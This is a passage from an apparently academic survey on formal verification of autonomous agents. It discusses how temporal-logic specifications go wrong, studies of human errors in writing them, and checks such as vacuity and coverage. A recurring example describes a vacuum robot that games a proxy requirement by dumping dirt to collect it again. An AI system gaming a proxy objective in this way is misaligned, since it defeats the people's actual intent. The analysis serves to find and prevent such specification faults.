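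They also mention a mixed case, in which the behaviour satisfies ψ and is undesirable only because φ is false. This case is common when properties are about beliefs, as with the robot whose camera misses a wall. A better camera would solve that problem, but no improvement to the vacuum cleaner's sensors would stop it from dumping dirt.

The rest of this section assumes that φ is true and the model checker is correct, so only ψ is in doubt. Russell and colleagues explain that we can't verify ψ as well, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to compare it with. Such a definition would be another specification, which could also be wrong.

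### Four cases

In this section, a program is right if all its runs are acceptable to the people responsible for it, and a specification is right if it permits exactly the acceptable runs. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| Program | Specification | Meaning of a pass | Meaning of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The program does what people want | Cannot occur |
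| Wrong | Right | Cannot occur | The program has a fault |
| Right | Wrong | The program does what people want, but the proof does not establish this | The specification forbids something acceptable |
| Wrong | Wrong | The specification permits the program's fault | The program and the specification disagree, and correcting either one alone may not be enough |

When Webster and colleagues planted an error in their aircraft agent, the program was wrong and the specification was right. The robots that collected and burned garbage did their job, but the requirement was wrong about the moment when the last piece burned. The program with the extra guard was wrong because the robot could never follow a path, but it passed because its only property was about obstacles.

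A counterexample from the model checker shows that the program and the specification conflict, but not which of them is wrong. Engineers conventionally blame the program, which is reasonable when they trust the specification more. But they sometimes blame the specification instead, as Webster and colleagues did when they replaced the property about turning right.

Model checking tends to expose specifications that forbid too much, because they often produce a counterexample that somebody then has to read. Specifications that permit too much tend to go unnoticed, since the check passes and there is no run to read.

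A specification that is too strict also weakens the guarantee less than one that is too loose. Let R be the set of runs the program can produce, S the runs the specification permits, and I the runs people would accept. A pass proves R ⊆ S, meaning that the specification permits every run of the program. People want R ⊆ I, which follows if S ⊆ I, meaning that the specification permits nothing unacceptable. This condition can hold even if the specification forbids some acceptable runs. The formula that kept an aircraft at the ramp forever after a forecast of fog was wrong in this safer way.

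### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a program has passed, and its users are unsure about the formula. Let s be the probability that the formula expresses the intent, and let q be the chance that the program behaves acceptably if the formula does not. Assume that a pass against a right formula guarantees acceptable behaviour. The probability of acceptable behaviour after the pass is then:

`s × 1 + (1 − s) × q = s + (1 − s)q`

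If s is 0.8 and q is 0.5, this comes to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. These values are illustrative, not measured, but 0.8 is not especially pessimistic for s. The larger aircraft study checked 23 properties. If each formula in such a set had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 23 were right would be 0.99²³, or about 79%.

Better proof tools cannot raise the result above 0.9, because the calculation already treats the proof as perfect. If the model checker had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the program always misbehaved when it was, the result would be 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, so a perfect checker would add less than one percentage point. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 would add five points. Tests that do not depend on the formula can help by raising q. With q at 0.9 and s still at 0.8, the result would be 0.98.

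A pass can change s, the probability that the formula is right. Suppose s is 80% before the check, and half of all first drafts of the program behave acceptably. A right formula passes exactly those drafts, while a wrong one is so weak that it passes every draft. In 100 checks, 40 drafts would pass against a right formula and 20 against a wrong one. After a pass, s is 40/60, or about 0.67, and the probability of acceptable behaviour is 0.83. A first draft that passes is therefore a reason to read the formula again. If programmers always correct the program until it passes, a pass doesn't change s.

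In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), Rushby uses similar arithmetic for safety-critical software. He takes from Bev Littlewood the idea of software that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail however long it runs. Perfection goes beyond correctness relative to the requirements, because it includes a judgement that the requirements are the right ones. Rushby assumes, very cautiously, that imperfect software always fails. This amounts to setting q to zero, so the probability of acceptable behaviour is at least s.

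### Reasons to trust a specification

A specification can be much shorter than the program it is used to check, which is one reason to think it is less likely to contain mistakes. That would make the assumption that the specification is right easier to accept. The first Gwendolen aircraft agent had 44 plans, and its specification covered three rules, which a pilot could assess in English without reading any code.

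Different people may also write the specification and the program, in which case a mistake by either will often show up as a disagreement between the two texts. Other people may have reviewed the specification long before the program existed. Luckcuck proposes that the skills a person needs to pass a driving test could serve as requirements for a driverless car. He adds an exception for situations where people would expect a human driver to break a rule, and somebody would have to write that exception too.

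Sometimes law or physics determines what the requirement should be. The authorities forbid aircraft to taxi without permission, so engineers don't have to guess what the authorities would prefer. For the cruise-control agent, the requirement came from the proof about moving cars.

Having different people write the program and the specification protects against shared mistakes less than it seems to. Rushby describes an earlier hope that several teams could write the same software separately and the system could take a majority vote of the results. If three versions each failed once in a thousand times, and independently, all three would fail together once in a billion. Both experiments and theory showed that engineers cannot ignore failures the versions have in common. A programmer and a specification writer who have read the same ambiguous rule can likewise make related mistakes.

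AJPF also links the specification to the program, because a formula has to use the program's own names for beliefs and actions. For example, the aircraft formula about intruders refers to an avoidance phase that exists only because somebody programmed it. The formula therefore depends on the aircraft agent, even though the Rules of the Air it translates do not.

### The dispute over program correctness

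Computer scientists and philosophers debated such proofs long before anyone checked BDI agents. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it and using the result elsewhere, and that nobody would do this with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program.

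That prediction was wrong. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list verified compilers and parts of operating systems, and Russell and colleagues cite seL4, a complete verified operating-system kernel. A computer can check a proof that nobody wants to read. But De Millo and colleagues also made three arguments about specifications that have held up better.

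- People start with an informal idea of what they need, and a program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step between them. Asperti and colleagues quote a reply that W. D. Maurer gave in the same year: a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal one, and neither is valid without the other. This accepts the objection and makes the informal step part of the job, but it gives no method for carrying it out.
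- The proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, its developers change the program with the specification in mind, or the reverse. Changing a formula after a counterexample can be right, as it was for the garbage robots. It becomes a problem when developers choose the new formula because the program satisfies it.
- Specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and they change daily or hourly. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. One reply is to verify a few important properties instead of a complete description, as the aircraft studies did. The specification is then short again, but the proof does not cover anything it leaves out.

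The computer scientist Leslie Lamport complained in a letter to the editor that the article had contrasted sensible engineering with only the most naive view of verification, though he admitted that quite a few people held that view.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, shifted the argument from programs themselves to how they relate to the world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated. People doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have been enough to prevent such a mistake.

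Smith's reason is that designers write a program in terms of a model, which leaves out most of the world. Some traffic lights, for example, rely on metal detectors under the road, and bicycles contain too little iron to trigger them. A proof relates the program to the model, but he says there is no theory of how the model relates to the world, where the program's actions have their effects.

He also asks whose intent counts. The people may want peace, the president may think that means a strong defence, and the defence department may think that means nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. The program can match the technician's instructions perfectly even if an earlier step was a mistake. For a BDI agent, the formula being checked comes near the end of a similar chain.

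In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin replies that leaving things out does not always distort what remains. Counting five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour and taste, but the count is still exactly right. He also argues that engineers can be rigorous about systems that depend on people by using a conditional specification, which has the same form as "if φ, then ψ": if the operator meets the operator's specification, the system meets its own. Whether anyone can prove that a system fulfils its requirements therefore depends on the logical form of the requirements. This is a good answer to the claim that proofs never establish anything about the world, but the requirements are still difficult to write, and Ladkin agrees with Smith that they are the potential weak point.

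The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. In Fetzer's view, a program is a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way, and deduction cannot guarantee what a machine will do. A critical letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that he had misrepresented the goal of verification as an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Hähnle's *Program and Code* uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a computer. A proof about the program is then possible, but applying it to the machine also requires assuming that the hardware works.

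Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it and the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. The same example shows how little a successful proof can mean, because the vacuum cleaner, the late robot and the taxi would all satisfy that specification.

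Rushby calls for a measured response to Fetzer's concerns, in which engineers reduce each hazard enough to meet the level of risk they accept for the system. Of the hazards within formal verification, he considers mistakes in writing the formulas the most important and flaws in the proof tools the least. He thinks that, with careful checking, an assessor could put the chance of such a mistake at around one in 10,000, and the chance that the tools had accepted a false theorem at one in 100,000 or less.

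Rushby leaves out the case where engineers correctly formalise the wrong requirement, even though he thinks wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as attributing "virtually all" software accidents to unsafe requirements. Both claims concern the causes of failures, so they do not show how often a specification is wrong.

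Rushby justifies the omission by considering small monitors that guard a larger system. Their requirements come directly from the safety case, the argument that the whole system is acceptably safe, so a mistake there would undermine much more than the monitor. This reasoning fits a robot's emergency stop but is less convincing for an agent that makes a vehicle's main decisions, especially if its programmers also wrote the requirements.

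In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) represents an agent as a rule that gives an action for every history of percepts and actions, and a standard of behaviour as a set of good histories. He uses Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can decide, to show that no procedure can determine for every agent whether it always keeps to a given standard. Particular agents can still be checked, and a model checker can decide the question for a program with finitely many states.

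Jilk's objection to layered systems is more serious. A component inside an agent might receive percepts and announce either "good" or "bad" as its choice. Its developers can easily prove that it always announces "good", but the rest of the agent determines what happens next. Jilk accepts that the agents of Fisher, Dennis and Webster are less trivial than this, but he thinks verifying them shows that their intentions are good and leaves out the hard part, which is how the system interprets its surroundings and carries out its decisions.

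He illustrates the difficulty with the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods of killing will always be incomplete. Forbidding the agent to cause a death covers every method, but it requires a definition of "cause".

Fisher and his colleagues had already said that their proofs cover what the agent tries to do. Proofs or tests of the other layers can cover some of what those proofs leave out, as the separate proof about moving cars did for cruise control. Jilk mainly argues against claims of certainty about general artificial intelligence, which would have to work in any environment. He concedes that limited and abstract verification can be useful for autonomous systems in a narrow, regulated domain, and most of the agents verified with AJPF are meant for such domains.

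### Requirements that suit the assumption

The assumption that the specification is right is most reasonable when the requirement is a short prohibition on the agent's own decisions and someone with authority settled its content before programming began. The rule against taxiing without permission is an example. The program can represent both the permission and the decision to taxi, and a pilot can tell whether the formula matches the rule.

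Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, recommends a similar requirement for agents that work out their behaviour as they run. Engineers would build a small trusted mechanism that blocks a harmful action unless a stated condition holds, rather than try to prove that the agent will never choose that action. The condition still has to be right, but it can be short enough for several people to examine.

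Another advantage of prohibitions is that people often know which way to err. If they are unsure whether a vehicle should stop ten or fifteen feet from a pedestrian, they can require fifteen, and a program that passes will also meet the ten-foot rule. This works only if the stricter rule does no harm elsewhere. For example, a robot that stops more readily may also stop more often beside a hazard.

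The assumption is much less reasonable when the requirement is a substitute for a broader purpose, as the amount of dirt collected was for a clean floor. Requiring the robot to collect more dirt would only make it dump more. The assumption is also less reasonable when the requirement uses terms that call for judgement, such as "all possible measures" or the "most ethical" plan. Engineers have to replace these terms with something the program can represent, and people who agree on the original words may disagree about the replacement.

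## How temporal specifications go wrong

The article on the rescue robots and satellites is useful for finding specification mistakes because it gives an English sentence with each formula, and the two sometimes don't match. Dennis and colleagues report that the properties discussed here passed. They may well have given AJPF the right formulas and made the mistakes only when typesetting the preprint, so the examples aren't evidence against the programs. But the examples do show that people who work professionally with temporal logic can write formulas that don't say what they mean.

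### "And" where the sentence needs "or"

One property of the satellite leader is that it never believes it has assigned satellite 1 to two positions at the same time. The preprint prints this formula (omitting the leader's name here):

`□B position(ag1,left) → ¬(B position(ag1,middle) ∧ B position(ag1,right))`

If we leave the `□` aside for now, the part after the arrow only forbids the satellite from having both the middle and right positions. A leader that gave it the left and middle positions would pass. Replacing `∧` with `∨` forbids the middle and right positions separately. The next formula in the preprint, which forbids two satellites from sharing the left-hand position, does use "or".

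| Positions given to satellite 1 | Acceptable? | Printed formula | Formula with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Left and middle | No | Passes | Fails |
| Left and right | No | Passes | Fails |
| Middle and right | No | Passes | Passes |
| All three | No | Fails | Fails |

The printed formula catches only one of the four bad combinations. With a different connective, it would catch three. The fourth needs a separate formula, because this one applies only when the satellite has the left-hand position.

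This mistake is easy to make because the English description of the satellite as "not in the middle and not on the right" contains an "and". But each half of that phrase has its own "not". If the formula instead has a single `¬` outside the brackets, the connective inside has to be "or".

### How far "always" reaches

A property of the rescue robot is that if it never believes it sees the human, it eventually believes of every square that it is there. The preprint gives this first in a short form and then written out for the nine squares, and it describes the longer version as the property actually checked. With `visits_all` standing for the nine statements `◇B at(0,0)`, `◇B at(0,1)` and so on, joined by "and", the two versions are:

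`(□¬B human) → visits_all`

`□(¬B human → visits_all)`

The short form, with the `□` before the arrow, matches the English. In the longer form, the `□` covers the whole implication, so whenever the robot does not see a human, it must go on to visit every square, counting the one it is on.

Suppose nobody is in the building, and the robot visits each of the nine squares once, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. This run satisfies the short form. It violates the longer form as soon as the robot leaves its starting square, because the robot then sees nobody and will never return to that square. A run in which the robot finds the person in the second square also satisfies the short form but violates the longer one.

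The robot in the preprint makes one sweep and stops, so it violates the longer formula, and AJPF should have returned a counterexample. Since Dennis and colleagues report a successful check, they presumably used a formula equivalent to the short form.

The two formulas about satellite positions have the reverse problem. In their English versions, `□` covers the whole implication, but the preprint has no bracket after it. By the usual convention, `□` then applies only to what immediately follows. The short form of the robot's property has to be read this way, so reading `□` more widely would fix the satellite formulas but make the robot's wrong. The formula about sharing a position therefore means that if the leader believes throughout the run that satellite 1 has the left-hand position, then in the first state it does not believe that another satellite has it too. A leader that starts without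 having assigned any positions satisfies the formula, even if it later gives the same position to all four satellites.

The property that the lifting robot eventually intends to free the human has no `□` in the preprint. As printed, it applies only to the first state of the run, when the robot has presumably not yet heard about any human.

### Writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) measured how often people make such mistakes. They began the work after two of them attended a roboticist's talk whose short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

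Their study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The other three rounds used versions of the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions. The participants were 57 students in 2021, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL (most of them worked in formal methods), and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether given runs satisfied given formulas.

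| Wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Every group found writing a formula harder than reading one. These rates do not apply directly to real specifications, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble. Each expert also wrote only two formulas. The students in 2021 were asked to check only the syntax of their formulas, although a tool that also checked the meaning might have caught some of their mistakes. But the questions were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, which are much simpler than an aircraft approaching an aerodrome.

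The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". Every question in every round drew at least one answer that lacked a necessary one, either at the front of the formula or around part of it. The next largest group of answers left something else unconstrained. For example, to require that x is true in exactly one state, a formula has to say that x is true at some point and that, whenever it is true, it is never true again:

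`◇x ∧ □(x → ○□¬x)`

Some participants wrote `◇(x ∧ ○□¬x)` instead, which means only that there is a last state in which x is true. A light that flashed five times and then stayed off would satisfy it.

Participants also added operators that did not belong. To express that a red light stays on until it goes off, some wrote `(□red) U ¬red`. If the light starts on, this formula requires it both to stay on forever and to go off, which is impossible. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, but by the standard definition of "until", a run that begins with the light off satisfies it immediately.

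In 18 answers from 2021, the students wrote a correct formula for a different but reasonable reading of the English. The researchers meant "Blue will turn on" to be true if the blue light was on now or later, but some students required it to be off first and then come on. These answers differed from the intended ones because the English was ambiguous and somebody had to choose a meaning, not because the students misunderstood the logic.

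In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in much larger collections of mistakes, using pairs of wrong and right formulas from students' exercises. A language model proposed general corrections, such as replacing one connective with another, and an algorithm tested how many pairs each correction explained. Of 6,106 pairs in propositional logic, which has no temporal operators, 334 (5.47%) had "or" where "and" was needed. Students also often reversed the implication in "only if" sentences. "Bob only goes if Celine does" means that if Bob goes, Celine goes, but many wrote that if Celine goes, Bob goes.

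The corrections explained 84% of the propositional pairs but only 36% of 7,210 pairs in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can distinguish what happens on some runs from what happens on all runs. Mistakes in temporal logic may be more varied, or the method may suit them less well. Every pair in the collection contains a mistake, so these percentages don't measure how often students make mistakes.

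Experts have trouble with real requirements as well. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes translating a driving-safety standard into temporal logic. The researchers had backgrounds in logic but still refined their draft formulas with a tool that displays example behaviour, which they found useful for themselves as well as for beginners. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still gives the difficulty of formalising requirements as a reason to let people label example runs instead of writing formulas.

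### Judging formulas that someone else wrote

A wrong formula would matter less if reviewers reliably noticed it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether they do in *STL*, using signal temporal logic, which adds numerical comparisons and time limits to the operators of LTL. For example, a formula can require that a robot stay more than one metre from a wall for the first 30 seconds.

The 62 participants each saw 30 pairs of a map and a specification from a game of capture the flag. The blue team had to bring a flag home without running into red players, who did not move. Participants had to decide whether every plan the specification allowed would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. If winning the game is the intent, the first answer is close to the condition S ⊆ I, that the specification permits nothing unacceptable.

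Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. They saw the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation for their errors.

Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win, but usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, a specification might require only that the blue player reach the flag within 30 steps. A reader can easily picture a safe route that satisfies it, but a route straight into a red player satisfies it too, and the reader has to think of that route to reject the specification.

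The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts do not usually practise checking specifications by hand, and that the task was new to everyone. They do not claim that their figures apply to people validating real robots.

In a follow-up, *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make readers look for losing routes that satisfied a specification. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that satisfied it before calling it invalid. Some of these participants also had software that checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

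| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 45%, because this study offered only two answers, so guessing would have given 50%. If participants had known some answers and guessed at random on the rest, they would have known about 18% of the answers in the earlier study and 30% in this one. The specifications in this study were also longer. Drawing three winning routes may not help much, because someone who overlooks the losing route can draw three others and approve the specification.

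Familiar words can make a formula harder to judge. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification referred to things in the real world, these readers reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. Agent properties contain many familiar words. A reader who sees `B safe` is likely to think about safety, although the formula tests only whether the program has stored the word.

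People can also notice that they have failed to write what they meant. In the user study in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants wrote formal specifications of how objects should be arranged, and tended to disagree that these captured what they had intended. The specifications were spatial rather than temporal, and the participants were judging their own work, but only they knew what they had intended.

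### Errors in finished systems

Quizzes do not measure how many mistakes survive the reviews and tests of a real project. Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software should interact with the rest of the system. Programmers had usually fixed simpler coding mistakes before this stage, so requirements problems may account for a larger share of these errors than of all errors. The requirements were also ordinary documents, not temporal formulas. Even so, a proof that the software met its documented requirements would leave errors in those requirements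 in place.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three systems that keep data consistent across several computers and had been proved correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to their surroundings, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. Specifications therefore accounted for about a fifth of the bugs, though that fraction is very rough because the study covered only three systems, all of them research projects. It may also be too low, because testers can only report a faulty specification if they have some other idea of what the system should do.

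### Which errors a model checker reveals

The writer of a temporal specification can give an operator the wrong scope, choose the wrong connective, leave out a case or use the wrong concept. The effect of the mistake determines whether a model checker will reveal it. The formula may be too weak and permit runs that people would reject, or too strong and forbid runs that they would accept.

| Mistake | Example | Effect | Result of the check |
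|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | `□` around the whole property about visiting every square | Too strong | A robot that searches once and leaves fails |
| Wrong scope | `□` only before the arrow in the property about shared positions | Too weak | A leader that assigns one position twice can pass |
| Wrong connective | "And" for "or" in the property about two positions | Too weak | A leader that gives one satellite the left and middle positions passes |
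| Missing case | Ranking crashes without considering people | Too weak | A taxi that hits a pedestrian to avoid a wall passes |
| Missing case | No allowance for fog that clears | Too strong | An aircraft that waits and then leaves fails |
| Wrong concept | Dirt collected in place of a clean floor | Both | A robot that cleans once fails, and one that dumps its dirt passes |

The same slip can make a formula stronger or weaker, depending on where it occurs. "A and B" is a stronger condition than "A or B", so writing "and" in place of "or" normally strengthens a formula. A negation reverses this, which is why the slip weakened the satellite property. The left side of an arrow also reverses it, because an implication is easier to satisfy when its condition is harder to meet. Moving `□` from the left side of the arrow to the front of the formula therefore strengthens the formula for two reasons,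 because the condition becomes easier to meet and the implication has to hold in every state. The opposite move weakens the formula for the same reasons.

A counterexample often reveals that a formula is too strong, but the mistake stays hidden if the program has no run that the formula wrongly forbids. For example, an aircraft program that never left the ramp after a forecast of fog would satisfy the faulty weather formula.

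If a formula's only flaw is that it is too weak, no counterexample will reveal that flaw. Any run that violates the formula would also violate the correct version, so the counterexample shows a real fault in the program. The engineer rightly fixes the program and keeps the formula. In an extreme case, the formula's condition never arises and every program passes.

This makes the results on human error more worrying than the percentages alone suggest. Leaving out an "always" or leaving something unconstrained usually makes a formula weaker. Greenman and colleagues labelled the mistakes in roughly 176 wrong formulas, and 106 of the labels were for these two kinds of mistake, although one formula could have several labels. The readers in the capture-the-flag study were worst at noticing specifications that permitted too much. The writer, the reviewer and the model checker therefore all tend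 to let the same kind of mistake through, so a second reviewer may help less than if their mistakes were independent.

A wrong concept of what a program should do can cause harm even when the check fails. Suppose engineers require a vacuum cleaner to keep collecting dirt, and the model checker returns a run in which the vacuum cleaner cleans the floor and stops. If they trust the requirement, they will change a good program so that it dumps its dirt and starts again. The experiments on temporal logic cannot show how common this is, because they gave participants the intent, either as an English sentence or as the rules of a game. The spacecraft errors come closer to showing it, because the engineers had to work out for themselves what the system needed.

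## Methods for checking the specification

Writers, reviewers and model checkers all tend to miss specifications that permit too much, but engineers have other ways to look for such mistakes. In *Specification*, Rozier (2016) calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. In one study of automated air traffic control, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs to a model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. In a follow-up study that compared many possible designs, preparing the inputs took more than 1,000 person-hours, while the 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each, or 135 hours in total.

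The inputs included a model of the system as well as the specification, so the figures don't show how long the specification alone took. Rozier singles out the specification because software is getting better at generating a system from one, but someone still has to write it. AJPF doesn't need a separate model of the agent. Rozier recommends debugging the specification's formulas before anyone relies on them.

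### Vacuous passes

The rescue robot's first property is that it never gives up its search early. In the preprint, Dennis and colleagues print it as:

`□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))`

The formula's condition, the part before the arrow, refers to a belief called `can_leave`, but the program printed with it adds `leave` instead. Taken literally, the formula is true whatever the robot does, even if it walks away at once, because the condition is never met. The journal version renames the belief, so the mismatch may have been only a slip in the preprint.

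A formula passes vacuously if one could replace some part of it with anything and it would still pass. When that part occurs only once, the tester needs to try only one replacement, either `true` or `false`, whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still passes, no other replacement could make it fail. In a simple implication, the tester puts `false` on the right of the arrow or `true` on the left, and a negation reverses the choice.

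Replacing everything to the right of the arrow with `false` gives `□(B can_leave → false)`, which means the robot never believes `can_leave`. This property also passes, so the original passed vacuously. When the original uses the correct name, the properties produced by replacement fail.

| Replacement | New formula | Run that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| `true` for `B leave` | `□(B found ∨ B area_empty)` | Any run, because the robot starts with neither belief |
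| `false` for `B found` | `□(B leave → B area_empty)` | The robot finds someone and leaves |
| `false` for `B area_empty` | `□(B leave → B found)` | The robot finds nobody and leaves |

These counterexamples are desirable because they show the robot doing its job in different ways. If the second formula had passed, the engineers would have learned that their environment model never let the robot find anyone. The same test would reveal an emergency-stop property that passes only because the environment model never supplies the percept `too_close`.

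Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh developed an automatic vacuity test at IBM and described their experience in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). Typically, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. *Vacuity in practice*, a later paper by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a rule about what a robot should do when its battery is empty passes vacuously if the robot always recharges in time.

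A vacuity test needs roughly one extra check for each part of the formula. The test is more difficult if the same part occurs several times, because `true` may make the formula harder to satisfy in one place and `false` in another. AJPF would have to rerun the program for each check, so the two-stage method with SPIN suits this test well. *LASA* (2025) applies vacuity checking to properties that a language model writes for computer chips.

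Some formulas contain a useless part whatever the program does. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives this example, in which the numbers in brackets are time limits:

`◇[0,10](speed > 100 ∨ ◇[0,10] speed > 80)`

Suppose a formula says that a vehicle's speed will exceed 100 or exceed 80 at some point in the first 20 time units. The first condition adds nothing, because any speed above 100 is also above 80. Whoever wrote it presumably meant something else. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a formula inherently vacuous if one can simplify it without changing its meaning. Engineers can test for this before writing any program.

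A formula can pass the replacement test and still be useless, like `□¬B bad` for the delivery cart, which has no belief called `bad`. Replacing `B bad` with `true` makes the formula fail, so the test finds no problem. A cruder check works better here, which is to look for a plan, rule or percept that could make each name in the formula true. This would catch both `bad` and `can_leave`.

The replacement test works only for formal properties. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the software around today's AI agents relies mostly on handwritten checks, such as running a command or a test suite, and that no equivalent test exists for these checks. A test suite could pass without anyone noticing that it contained no tests.

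### Changing the program to see whether a property fails

Vacuity tests change the formula, whereas coverage tests change the program. Kupferman's survey *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* argues that the two are essentially the same idea. In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* (2001), Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues start from a program that satisfies its specification and change one value in one of its states. If the changed program violates the specification, the specification covers that state; otherwise, the value did not matter to the proof.

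The obstacle-and-path robot has four cases to change. Suppose the stopping plan correctly has priority, and consider two properties: the robot stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows the path if it believes there is a path and does not believe there is an obstacle.

| Percepts | Correct command | Changed command | Stopping property | Path property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Follow path | Passes | Passes |
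| Obstacle only | Stop | None | Fails | Passes |
| Path only | Follow path | None | Passes | Fails |
| Obstacle and path | Stop | Follow path | Fails | Passes |

The stopping property covers two of the four cases, and the two properties together cover three. A robot that tried to follow a path when it perceived neither a path nor an obstacle would still satisfy both properties. Someone has to decide whether this matters and add a third property if it does.

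Coverage also helps with the badly repaired robot, whose extra guard kept it from ever following a path. That robot satisfies the stopping property non-vacuously, because obstacles do appear and it does stop. But the property would still hold if the robot's command in the path-only case changed, so a coverage test would report that case. An engineer who looked there would find the robot standing still. If the engineer assumed the program was right, they might add a property requiring the robot to stand still, which would improve coverage but make the fault part of the specification.

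An uncovered state may also mean that the program contains something unnecessary, as Chockler and colleagues note. There is a further complication when a run visits the same state many times, because the tester can change every visit or only one. Consider a robot that never leaves its base:

- It satisfies `◇at_base`. Changing one visit makes no difference, but changing all of them makes the formula fail.
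- It also satisfies `□at_base ∨ □¬at_base`, meaning that it is always at its base or never there. Changing all the visits makes no difference, but changing one makes the formula fail.

Chockler and colleagues therefore add a third definition that lets the tester change any selection of visits. Under this definition, the state is covered in both examples.

The simplest way to measure coverage is to repeat the whole check for every state. For the larger satellite check, at 79 minutes for each of 16,609 states, this would take about two and a half years for a single value. Chockler and colleagues avoid this by reusing sets of states that the model checker has computed. A rougher test for agent programs would be to delete one plan at a time and repeat the check. For the first Gwendolen aircraft agent, this would need 44 more checks per property. If every property still passed without a certain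 plan, either the specification omits what the plan is for or the agent doesn't need it.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, a recent paper from Amazon, applies coverage to programs in Dafny, the language used in the *Safe-ROS* study. Its method identifies which parts of the code and specification a proof used. It can warn about code that no requirement constrains, redundant requirements, and contradictory assumptions, which would let anything be proved. The warnings were useful on a large collection of real Dafny code, and the extra computing time was reasonable.

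### Rules that no agent can follow

Suppose a robot must keep returning to its base, `□◇at_base`, and must also eventually stay at the gate forever, `◇□at_gate`. Each rule is reasonable alone, but if the base and the gate are different places, the two together are unsatisfiable, meaning no run satisfies both.

Rozier explains how to use an ordinary model checker to test whether the formulas in a specification conflict. The engineer gives the checker a universal model, which contains every possible run because each basic statement can be true or false in any state, and uses it to check the claim that the formulas are never all true together. A counterexample is a run on which they are all true. If there is none, the formulas conflict. Rozier recommends testing each formula, its negation, and all the formulas together in this way. If a formula's negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is true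 on every run, so any program would pass.

Without this test, an engineer might keep changing a program that could never pass. Rules can also be satisfiable and still impossible for an agent to follow:

`□(B obstacle → A stop)`

`□(B path → A follow_path)`

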